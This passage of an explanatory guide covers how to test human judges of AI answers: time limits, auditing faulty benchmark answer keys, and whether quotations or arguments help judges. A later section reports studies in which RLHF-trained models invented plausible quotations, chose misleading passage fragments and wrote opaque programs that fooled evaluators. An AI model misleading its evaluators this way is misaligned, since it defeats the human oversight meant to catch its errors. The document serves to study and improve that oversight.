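The table leaves out one participant from each task. One, working alone, scored 89% on QuALITY in five minutes, while the other four averaged 49%. The other scored 84% on MMLU, against 57%. Bowman and colleagues could not entirely rule out cheating, but their other contact with these two suggested that the first was a very fast reader and the second was very good at trivia.

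Removing them makes sense in a sandwiching experiment, because the participants must be worse than the model. But it makes the assistant look more helpful, since someone who scores 89% unaided has little to gain. Including them would raise the unaided averages to about 57% on QuALITY and 63% on MMLU. A company testing how its own reviewers would perform has no reason to exclude the best one.

A time limit also affects people differently. Five minutes was far too short for four of the participants but apparently long enough for the fifth, a fast reader.

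#### Feedback and confident mistakes

Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the assistant worked, which a person with a real unanswered question can't do. They don't seem to have learned much from this, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves. Still, they never had to decide whether their method was reliable enough to use, which is one of the main difficulties that sandwiching is meant to study.

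Participants became much more confident with the assistant. Their average confidence rose from 38% to 75% on QuALITY, which is close to their actual accuracy, and from 54% to 80% on MMLU, which is somewhat above it. The more serious problem is that the weighted vote made most of its mistakes at its maximum confidence of 99%. It reached that level on 89 of the QuALITY questions and got 88% of them right, so these questions account for about 11 of its 14 mistakes on the whole set. On MMLU, about 16 of its 22 mistakes came with maximum confidence. Sending only the uncertain answers to an expert would have missed most of the errors.

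One participant had to say which style of leadership got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. The correct answer was authoritarian. The participant sensibly asked the assistant the question in several ways, resetting the conversation each time. One reply put democratic leadership first, and another said a "participative" style beat both democratic and authoritarian leadership. The participant chose democratic. The question had no time limit, and more time with the same assistant might not have helped, because the participant did not know the experiment and could not look it up.

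Time pressure also changed how people checked. Participants reset the conversation twice per question on MMLU, but only once in every ten questions on QuALITY. On MMLU, some asked the assistant separately whether each option was true, to see if its answers were consistent. They rarely did this on QuALITY, perhaps because they had no time. Instead, they mostly asked for quotations and searched the story for them, which is quicker and probably a better test when the text is available.

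The model in these experiments was also weak by current standards. Claude 3 Opus alone later scored 90.5% on QuALITY and 86.8% on MMLU, higher than the best human-model teams in the table. The teams improved on a model that was right about 60% of the time, which doesn't show that people would improve on one that is right 90% of the time. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants failed to improve on a model that was right 75% of the time.

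### The same model with a different gap

Claude 3 Opus scores 3 points below the untimed readers' 93.5%, so the verification gap measured against them is slightly negative. It scores 42 points above people who had five minutes and no help, whose accuracy was 48.6%. The figures come from different samples of questions, and the people were answering questions rather than judging answers, but these differences could hardly account for a 45-point swing. A reported gap on QuALITY is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the judges had.

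The time limit alone doesn't predict how accurate people will be. The timed workers in the original QuALITY tests averaged 48.2% with 45 seconds, and Bowman's participants, working alone, were about as accurate with five minutes, averaging 48.6%. But the groups differed in other ways. The 45-second workers had passed a reading test, received 20 cents for each right answer, and had a lot of practice. They also read the question before the clock started. A tester who borrows a time limit from a published study, such as the three minutes that Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators, should not expect the same accuracy.

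### Does more checking time make people more accurate?

The clearest evidence that cutting time does harm comes from patent offices. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the time they could spend on each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid on average. Their false acceptance rate therefore probably rose. The examiners' decisions had real consequences, but they were reviewing patent applications, not AI answers.

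Recent studies of people checking AI output or using AI help show a less simple relationship between time and accuracy. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court files in cases that a court could decide without hearing from the defendant. With an AI assistant that cited the files, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time. They probably saved this time by searching less for documents.

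*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that showed what a task required and what an AI agent had assumed while doing it. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. If the researchers had measured only speed and confidence, the interface would have looked like an improvement.

How reviewers use their time may matter more than how much they have. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) studies reviews of drafted briefs that contained a wrong figure. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, the reviewer corrected it, and in the 16 reviews that left the error in, the reviewer had never looked at such a line. The paper also argues mathematically that a reviewer who overrates whoever wrote the draft will check less and miss more. If reviewers are missing errors for that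 reason, a longer time limit won't help much, because they will finish early.

To measure how time affects the accuracy of judgments, the tester has to assign different time limits at random. Comparing quick judgments with slow ones from the same experiment can easily give the wrong answer, because people spend longer on questions they find difficult. Slow judgments may therefore be less accurate even when every extra minute helps.

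### Choosing a limit

The tester should first write down what the limit stands for. If a real reviewer will have five minutes per answer, the test should use five minutes, even if people do badly. If the limit is meant to imitate a judge who lacks the model's knowledge, the tester should interpret the results more cautiously, because a hurried reader can still check any sentence that someone points out.

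A time limit that comes from a shortage of staff is worth questioning before anyone tests it. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the condition that the number of answers multiplied by the time each proper review takes must not exceed the reviewers' total time. Suppose one reviewer has 40 hours a week for 480 answers, or five minutes each, but a proper review takes 15 minutes. Suppose also that the model is right 80% of the time, so 384 of the answers are right before review.

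When time is short, checking some answers properly can be better than checking all of them badly. If the reviewer properly checks a random 160 answers and gets 90% of them right, the total number of correct answers rises to 400. If they spend five minutes on every answer and always follow their own opinion, with the 49% accuracy of Bowman's unaided participants, the total falls to about 235. Real reviewers would often defer to the model, which would reduce this loss, but they would also catch fewer of its mistakes.

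The time needed per answer also falls when several answers concern the same document. The untimed QuALITY readers took about 50 to 60 minutes to read a passage, answer 20 questions about it, and answer three more about the quality of each question. That is at most three minutes per question, while five minutes was too little for most of Bowman's participants. A manager who gives each reviewer a whole document and all the answers about it may not need to choose between speed and careful reading.

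Once the purpose is clear, the tester should pilot several limits, perhaps 1, 5 and 15 minutes, and include a group with no limit. Parrish and colleagues tried 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Each judge should see a question only once, with the limit assigned at random. Small pilots can mislead because, at around 50% accuracy, it takes about 200 independent judgments at each limit for a ten-point difference to be twice its standard error. Judges also need practice first, or the tester may mistake their improvement over the first few rounds for an effect of the limit.

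A moderate time limit is usually best for comparing kinds of help. If the limit is so short that unaided judges score close to chance, it is hard to see whether misleading help makes them worse. Good help has no room to improve their scores if the limit is long enough for them to do as well as untimed readers. The tester should choose the limit before seeing which kind of help does best under it.

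The group with no limit shows whether these judges could answer the questions at all. If that group scores 90% and the five-minute group scores 50%, the time limit causes most of the errors. If both groups score 50%, the cause is more likely to be missing knowledge, a lack of effort or a faulty answer key, and extending the limit would waste money.

The tester should also record how long each judgment took, whether the judge opened the source, and how often time ran out. The tester should count blanks separately, because "no decision yet" and "this answer is right" have very different consequences. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends allowing more time than a competent reviewer needs and comparing the median review time with the time allowed. If judges with five minutes typically finish in one, the limit isn't constraining them. They may find the questions easy, or they may be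 accepting the model's answers without checking. The tester can tell which by measuring their accuracy on answers known to be wrong.

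## Choosing hard questions and checking their answer key

A time limit can make a question hard to judge, and so can a long source, the need for specialist knowledge, a long chain of reasoning, or the lack of a single right answer. The tester needs to know which of these applies, because it determines who can judge the answers and who can write the answer key.

When the source is a long story, an ordinary reader with an hour to read it can help write the answer key, and an equally able reader with only five minutes can be the judge.

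Specialist questions need experts to write the answer key and people from outside the field as judges. One expert is often not enough. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews of 2,500 very hard questions in over a hundred subjects. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the answer. Some questions also draw on the contributors' own experiments, which outsiders may be unable to check.

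An expert may be able to follow every step in a long chain of reasoning, but a single bad step can ruin the conclusion. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians check 200 solutions that three leading models of the time wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Although the mathematicians had the official solutions, the work took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or more than two and a half hours per solution.

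The mathematicians counted a step as wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake or on a result that the model hadn't properly justified. By this strict standard, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. A judge who spot-checks a few steps could easily accept a wrong solution.

Pandit and colleagues also asked models to do the checking, and the weaker ones marked nearly every step as correct. The three models that wrote the solutions were usually better at checking their own steps than at getting them right, which Pandit and colleagues see as grounds for optimism. But the comparison favors the checkers. If 60% of a solution's steps are right, a checker that approves everything also scores 60%. To score higher, it only has to reject more bad steps than good ones.

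An ambiguous question has to be fixed before anyone can write an answer key for it. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, give the example of a question about the energy of a quantum magnet. It didn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. Ambiguous questions are easy to mistake for difficult ones, because both produce low scores and disagreement among experts. A useful test is to ask the experts who disagree to write down their assumptions. If each accepts the other's answer under the other's assumptions, the question is ambiguous.

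### What a faulty key does to the scores

Suppose 10 of the 100 questions in a test have faulty keys. A model gets 80% of the 90 sound questions right and never matches a faulty key. The tester marks 28 of its answers wrong, 18 because the model made a mistake and 10 because the key was faulty. So about 36% of the answers marked wrong were checked against a faulty key, and the model scores 72% instead of 80%.

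As models improve, errors in the key account for a larger share of their wrong marks. A model that gets 95% of the sound questions right makes only four or five mistakes of its own but loses 10 marks to errors in the key, so about 69% of its wrong marks are faulty. No model can score above 90% on this test without repeating some of the key's errors.

Faulty keys also distort the verification gap, because the tester scores the judge against the same key. Suppose the judge gets 60% of the sound questions right, so the true gap with the first model is 20 points. If the judge never matches a faulty key either, the measured gap is 18 points (72% minus 54%). But judges may fall for the same plausible mistakes as the people who write the keys. If the judge agrees with all 10 faulty keys, the judge's measured accuracy is 64% and the measured gap is only 8 points.

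### Why sets of hard questions collect faulty keys

Test makers often keep only the questions that current models fail. This removes most of the sound questions but hardly any with faulty answer keys, because a model that answers one of those correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have faulty keys, and a filter keeps only the questions a model gets wrong. If the model gets 90% of the sound questions right, the filter keeps 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share with faulty keys rises from 5% to 34%. If the model gets 98% right, the share rises to 72%. Selecting questions that people got wrong, as QuALITY's HARD label does, can have a similar effect.

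Phan and colleagues used a filter of this kind for Humanity's Last Exam. Contributors had to test each question on several leading models before submitting it. All the models had to get a short-answer question wrong, and all but one had to get a multiple-choice question wrong. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. If every faulty question got through, the filter would have multiplied their share by about five, turning 3% into 16%. This estimate is rough because some attempts may have been new versions of the same question and the reviewers later rejected most of the 13,000.

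The human review was not designed to catch all of these faults. The reviewers had graduate degrees, but they did not have to verify a contributor's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. Contributors were competing for a $500,000 prize pool and could become co-authors of the paper if the organisers accepted one of their questions.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) puts the number of these questions at 321. Using one of its agents and independent experts, FutureHouse found that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. It found support for about half, and about a fifth depended on interpretation.

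One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have made only a few atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Models easily get a question like this wrong, but it doesn't test much knowledge of chemistry.

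Phan and colleagues revised their paper in response. They ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which several reviewers checked each question and its author could reply. They estimated the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%, or 25% when a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. The second figure is fairly close to FutureHouse's. Their estimate for the whole public set was 15.4%. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they would keep correcting.

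So part of the dispute is about how many experts have to object before an answer key counts as faulty. The organisers' point about unpublished experiments is also reasonable, since an answer can conflict with the literature and still be right. But users of the exam can't confirm such an answer, and even 15% is a lot of doubtful questions in a test meant to measure the best models.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They passed 641 unchanged, revised 1,170 and left 689 unresolved. Many of the revisions affected only the explanation that accompanies the answer, but 624 of them, about a quarter of the exam, changed the question or the answer itself.

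They then tested seven models on the text-only questions among those 624. The models scored between 8% and 20% on the original versions and between 43% and 52% on the corrected ones. So models do sometimes match the key on a flawed question, unlike the model in the worked example. Across all the text-only questions, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33% to 43%, and the other models' scores rose by similar amounts. The models ranked in the same order before and after the corrections, so the faults mattered little for identifying the best of the seven.

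The corrected key may also contain errors. Zhai and colleagues used leading models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, and experts made the final decisions. Leading models often make the same mistakes, and an expert who sees the same wrong answer from several of them may be tempted to accept it.

### The physics audit

In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues, a Yale-led team, published an audit of six physics benchmarks. Faculty and graduate researchers sorted the apparent failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol into three groups. A *benchmark error* is a defective question or answer key. A *grader error* occurs when the question and key are sound but the marking program rejects a correct answer. A *model error* is a real mistake by the model on a sound question.

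For four of the benchmarks, the reviewers looked at every question that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a preliminary run:

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

One question in HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, asked for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos *θ*. Neither quantity can be negative, but the answer key gave the ratio as −√2. The correct value is 2 − √2. The contributor had derived the right formula but made an arithmetic error in the last line. Some grader errors were just as basic. PHYBench's marking program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same value.

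GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy on HLE-Physics, over four attempts, was 47.3% before the audit and 78.7% after it. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, its average went up from 61.0% to 87.2%. The rise on CMT-Benchmark is much better evidence than the rise on HLE-Physics.

The reviewers dropped the 86 defective questions from HLE-Physics, leaving 116 of the original 202. GPT-5.6-Sol had already produced an accepted answer to 104 of those 116 in the preliminary run, where it had up to five attempts. If a model scored nothing on the 86 dropped questions, removing them would raise its score from 47.3% to about 82% without anyone correcting an answer, so deletion alone could explain the whole rise.

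Deleting a defective question is reasonable, and Ansari and colleagues say that the model's solution was often correct when the key was wrong. But nobody reviewed the 104 accepted questions, so any wrong key that matched a wrong answer stayed in the test. The result also depends on the reviewers being right about the 86. If ten of those questions were sound and the model always got them wrong, its corrected score would be 72%.

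Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and gave the same label 71% of the time, with a third person settling the rest. Most of the disagreements were about whether to blame the benchmark or the grader, which doesn't affect whether the model was at fault. But in 22 cases, only one of the two reviewers blamed the model, and 22 is more than the 12 model errors in the final count. The reviewers could also see the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, which may have influenced them. When a question was defective and the model had also made a mistake, the rules required them to record only the benchmark error.

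The CMT-Benchmark audit avoids the worst of these problems. Experts reviewed all 50 questions, regardless of how the model had answered, and found faults in 30, of which they repaired 29 and dropped one. Dropping one question can't raise the model's score by much more than a point, so the repairs must account for most of the 26-point rise. But the repairs could have made some questions easier by spelling out an assumption, and only one expert reviewed each question.

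The rise on CritPt, a set of 70 research-level challenges, was larger than either of these. GPT-5.6-Sol went from 32.3% on all 70 to 87.5% on the 54 that remained after the audit. The official answers are private, so the reviewers worked out their own. Against the reviewers' answers, the model scored 82.6% on 56 challenges before anyone repaired the wording of the problems. Leaving out the other 14 can't explain most of this rise, because even if the model had failed all 14, its original score on the 56 would have been only about 40%. Most of the difference must come from the answer key, the marking or the way the testers ran the model. Anthropic separately corrected 31 of the problem statements and measured 88.4% for its Claude Fable 5.1.

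People who judge answers like these can learn from GPT-5.6-Sol's remaining mistakes. One question asked for the sum of several symmetry factors, which are numbers used in particle physics calculations. In all four attempts, the model found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. A judge who couldn't have calculated any of the factors might still have caught this mistake by rereading the question.

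### Can people still write the key?

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, argue that people can no longer reliably write and verify questions that challenge the best models. They call this the *post-comprehension regime*, in which at least one of these is true: people can't reliably write such questions, can't verify a proposed answer key, can't evaluate a whole answer, or can't tell a hard question from a badly posed one.

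One proposal is to do without an answer key. One model writes a question and has to defend its own answer. A second model then answers the question, and the first can object by pointing to a specific error. A panel of other models rules on the objection, and people decide if the panel isn't unanimous. An answer counts as correct if no objection to it succeeds. This leaves people with much less work, because checking one alleged error in a long proof can be easy even when checking the whole proof is not.

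Marro and colleagues tried this on mathematics with eight models. The resulting ranking agreed well with the models' scores on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. People had to rule on only 61 claims in the main experiment. The obvious weakness is that a wrong answer may go unchallenged. In 1,201 cases, the model that wrote the question accepted the other model's answer, which would have counted as correct even if both had made the same mistake.

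The recent audits only partly support the claim that people can't do this work. Many of the faults in Humanity's Last Exam come from a process that kept the questions models failed and then gave reviewers a few minutes with each. People can easily check whether a ratio can be negative. The physicists also produced their own answers to 54 CritPt challenges, although they could use AI tools. But they left 14 challenges unaudited because they couldn't find enough experts in the right subfields, and that shortage will probably get worse as questions get harder.

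Marro and colleagues are less convincing about formal proofs, in which a computer checks every step. They argue that when an AI writes a formal proof too long to read, people have to trust the AI. But the proof checker is a separate program that applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, and many questions have no formal version.

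Hard questions are also plentiful. Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and had not fully solved any of them. But few hard questions have answers that somebody already knows. Questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number, don't require a known answer, but they cover only a small part of what people want to ask.

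### How to audit a key

A tester who has a set of hard questions and a model's marked answers can check the key as follows.

1. **Decide what counts as a fault.** Record separately whether the question is clear, whether the key is right, whether the marking is right and whether the model's answer is right. A single label per question hides cases where both the key and the model are wrong.

2. **Sample from both kinds of mark.** Draw questions at random from those marked right as well as those marked wrong. If the budget is small, it is better to review fewer of each than to skip the right ones.

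3. **Have reviewers work before they look.** Give each reviewer the question alone and ask for an answer, or at least an outline of one. The CritPt and CMT-Benchmark reviewers had to outline their own approach before reading the official solution. Then show the key and the model's answer in random order, without saying which is which.

4. **Use two reviewers and allow "can't tell".** Bring in a third when they disagree, and let the question's author reply. Report how often the first two disagreed. Allow enough time, which for a long proof may mean hours.

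5. **Repair questions where possible.** Deleting them changes the test, usually in the model's favour if the reviewers only looked at its failures. After a repair, run the model and the judges again on the new version.

6. **Scale the results up to the whole test.** Suppose the key marks 700 answers right and 300 wrong, and the reviewers check 100 of each. They find that 30 of the answers marked wrong are actually right, which suggests about 90 in the full set. They also find that 5 of those marked right are actually wrong, which suggests about 35. The corrected accuracy is (700 + 90 − 35)/1,000, or 75.5%, with a standard error of about 2 points. An audit of the failures alone would have given 79%.

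7. **Report a range for unresolved questions.** Calculate the score once with all of them counted as right and once with all of them counted as wrong. If 5% of the questions are unresolved, the two scores will be 5 points apart. Then score the judges against the corrected key too.

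## Giving the judge quotations and explanations

A tester who has a sound answer key and a sensible time limit must still decide what to show the judge besides the answer. A judge who sees only the answer can compare it with what they already know or go by how plausible it sounds, but neither helps much on a hard question. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people whether tricky claims drawn from Wikipedia were true. Those who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

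We can help the judge by providing evidence or an explanation. *Evidence* is material the judge can check without trusting whoever supplied it, such as a short verbatim quotation (a *snippet*) or a source they can open. An *explanation* is an argument for the answer, which the judge has to evaluate. Most chatbot answers mix the two.

Two of the Wikipedia claims show why the difference matters. One was the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to argue that this was false, it wrote that there had been proposals for future missions, so more than one spacecraft must have visited, and that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted the claim. A careful reader can reject this argument without knowing anything about Neptune. The other claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers, with 2,326 wins.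 ChatGPT's explanation in favour repeated that he ranked third. He ranked fifth, but the judge needs the source to discover that, because the explanation contains no sign of the error.

### An experiment that separated quotations from arguments

Parrish and colleagues designed their experiment to measure the effects of quotations and explanations separately. Fourteen freelance writers read whole passages from a draft of QuALITY and argued for the answers they were assigned, without being told which answers were right. The released data contain 2,944 arguments about 112 passages. Half of the arguments are for right answers, and each argument has an average of 2.4 quotations.

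The judges were 194 online workers who had scored above 90% on a short reading test. They had 90 seconds with the material and chose between two answers. In the first condition they had only the passage. In the second they also had the quotations for each answer, and in the third they had the arguments as well. Three people judged each question in each condition, and nobody judged the same question twice. About a tenth of the tasks were easy ones the researchers had planted to catch people who weren't trying. The median judge got 89% of those right, so most of the judges were trying.

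The researchers reported accuracy separately for three groups of questions, according to how they had picked the wrong answer:

| Why the researchers picked this wrong answer | Passage only | Passage and quotations | Passage, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers often chose it, and careful readers rated it the best wrong answer | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers often chose it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
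| Careful readers rated it the best wrong answer | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, though it stayed higher than with the passage alone. Parrish and colleagues rightly conclude only that the arguments had no clear benefit. The data imply more than 4,000 judgments per condition, so a 5-point gain from the quotations is unlikely to be chance, but a 2-point loss from the arguments could be.

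The quotations helped even though half of them supported wrong answers, probably because a judge with 90 seconds and 5,000 words mainly needs help finding the relevant part. Each quotation marked a place where somebody who knew the story thought the answer was, and clicking it took the judge there. Judges with quotations were also faster, taking a median of 54 seconds, compared with 69 for those who had only the passage.

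In a survey afterwards, people who said they had read the quotations turned out to be more accurate in both conditions that included them. Whether people said they had read the arguments made no significant difference. (Reading the quotations may partly be a sign of a more careful judge.)

Quotations can still mislead judges by their number alone. Each additional quotation for an answer raised the chance that a judge would choose it by 2.8 points when judges saw only quotations, and by 4.2 points when they also saw arguments. Every ten extra words of argument added 1.2 points. Right and wrong arguments didn't differ significantly in length, so length didn't help judges tell which answer was right. A tester who shows evidence for two competing answers should therefore give each the same number of quotations.

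### Why the arguments added nothing

Of the 91 judges who completed the survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading. Another 51 said they used the arguments, and the other 19 gave answers that fit neither description. Ignoring the arguments was reasonable, since the judges knew that half of them were for wrong answers. But judges who mistrusted the arguments were no more or less accurate than the others, so mistrust can't be the whole explanation.

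Parrish and colleagues also point out that the two writers worked independently. Neither could say what was wrong with the other's argument, which is arguably what a judge would most want to know. The researchers suggested letting the writers reply to each other, but their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), found no benefit either.

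Giving judges more time barely changed their accuracy. Several people in the pilot studies said they hadn't had enough time to read the arguments, so the researchers raised the limit from 60 seconds to 90 for half the questions in the second round, and from 90 to 120 for half of those in the third. The small gain in accuracy appeared mainly among judges who had only the passage, so the time limit probably wasn't why the arguments didn't help.

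The median time for judges who had the arguments was only 3 seconds longer than for those who had quotations alone. Two arguments at the maximum length total perhaps 170 words, which most people take around 40 seconds to read. So the judges must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the passage and quotations. If they spent less time on the evidence, the arguments had to be at least as useful as the reading they replaced to avoid making the judgments worse.

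The pay may have encouraged judges to skim, even though it rewarded accuracy. They earned 15 cents per task plus 40 cents for a right answer, or about 43 cents on average at 70% accuracy. At 80 seconds per task, including reading the question, a judge who could move straight on to another task would earn about 11 cents for every 20 seconds. Spending 20 more seconds on the current task would earn more only if it raised the chance of a right answer by at least 27 percentage points.

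Parrish and colleagues are careful not to claim that explanations never help. Their arguments came from people rather than models, and the judges saw an argument for each side. A person who asks a chatbot a question usually sees only an argument for the answer it gave.

### What happens when training rewards persuasive arguments

The human writers in that experiment earned more when judges believed them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can give a model a similar incentive. Wen and colleagues tried to measure the effect on judges in the experiment whose false acceptance rates came up earlier.

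They used two small models that are now very old, Llama-2-7B for QuALITY questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming problems. For QuALITY they used the two rewards described earlier, one imitating people's verdicts on arguments and the other based on users' general preferences between chatbots.

The programming reward was simpler. Evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 tests per program on average, most of them easy, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than actual correctness did (0.49).

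The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. On QuALITY, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per answer. On programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program. *Approval* in the table is the share of outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

| | QuALITY, reward from verdicts on arguments | QuALITY, reward from general preferences | Programming |
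|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely rose in any of the three. If we treat it as constant, we can work out whether the extra approval went to right or wrong outputs. Accepting more wrong outputs raises approval and evaluators' errors by the same amount, while accepting more right outputs raises approval and lowers errors. On programming, approval and errors both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs.

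The first QuALITY reward had a worse effect. Evaluators' errors rose by 15.6 points while approval rose by only 6, so evaluators must also have rejected more of the right answers, around 10 points more if the model was right half the time. Someone tracking only approval would have seen a modest improvement and missed the rise in errors.

The evaluators tried as hard after training as before. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes both times, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the later programs. Between 71% and 90% of individual evaluators got worse, depending on the task and reward, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

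The QuALITY model invented evidence even before training, but much of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, it was better at inventing believable evidence. On a question about open-access publishing, it produced what looked like quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained model picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. It also mostly stopped contradicting itself, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

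The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on running tests. One wrong program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote for it, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests.

Searching the passage for the quoted words would have exposed the invented quotations, but not the bad programs or the real fragments that the model had chosen misleadingly.

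### How far the training result holds up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious problems with the QuALITY training. The code cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that supplied the reward did not receive any of the story.

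So the model in training usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognise it. Training could only improve how good the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model learned to give the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general-preference reward, using a newer model, Llama 3.1, that could reason before answering. Both this model and the reward model were given the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories and again hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only this setting. They also found that the code for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged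 the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read.

In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues replied that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software and still affects companies with less computing power. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

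That second point describes many real raters fairly, but Wen and colleagues presented their set-up as ordinary RLHF, and a developer who wanted correct answers would not choose to train on stories that lacked them. The critique makes the QuALITY experiment weak evidence about normal training. An additional experiment by Wen and colleagues also suggests this. When they rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and false acceptances rose much less.

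The finding about judges is more secure. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and the faults in training don't change what the evaluators did. They had the full passage and three minutes, and they accepted many more wrong answers after the arguments had become more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. A developer can reduce that incentive by ensuring that the person or model giving the reward can see the source and has time to use it.

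Wen and colleagues tried an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did hardly better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model.

### Explanations and over-reliance

*Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong output because a model gave it. An explanation might reduce over-reliance by exposing bad reasoning, or increase it by making a wrong answer look well supported.

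In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 people decide whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer logic questions like those used for American law school admissions. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions. One group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or one or two sentences defending the recommended answer.

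On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also explained its choice. On every task, adding explanations of any form did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the recommendation and confidence alone. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

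Poor writing doesn't seem to be the cause, because the explanations for the logic questions came from a test-preparation book or from a researcher imitating its style. Switching to human-written explanations didn't significantly help on the reviews either.

For the book reviews, however, explanations made people slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this is because most people could see those mistakes for themselves. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the obvious errors and begun to trust the AI less. Someone judging answers to hard questions can neither see the mistakes for themselves nor learn afterward whether they were right.

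Many earlier studies found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in these studies the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was helping. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87%. Anything that persuades people to agree more often with a much better AI will raise their accuracy, even if it never helps them catch a mistake.

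Si and colleagues directly compared explanations with evidence. They used 200 claims that people had written to fool others, half true and half false. Each of five groups had 16 participants, who each judged 20 claims with no time limit. The evidence for each claim was ten paragraphs that a search program had found in Wikipedia. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which was given the same paragraphs and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

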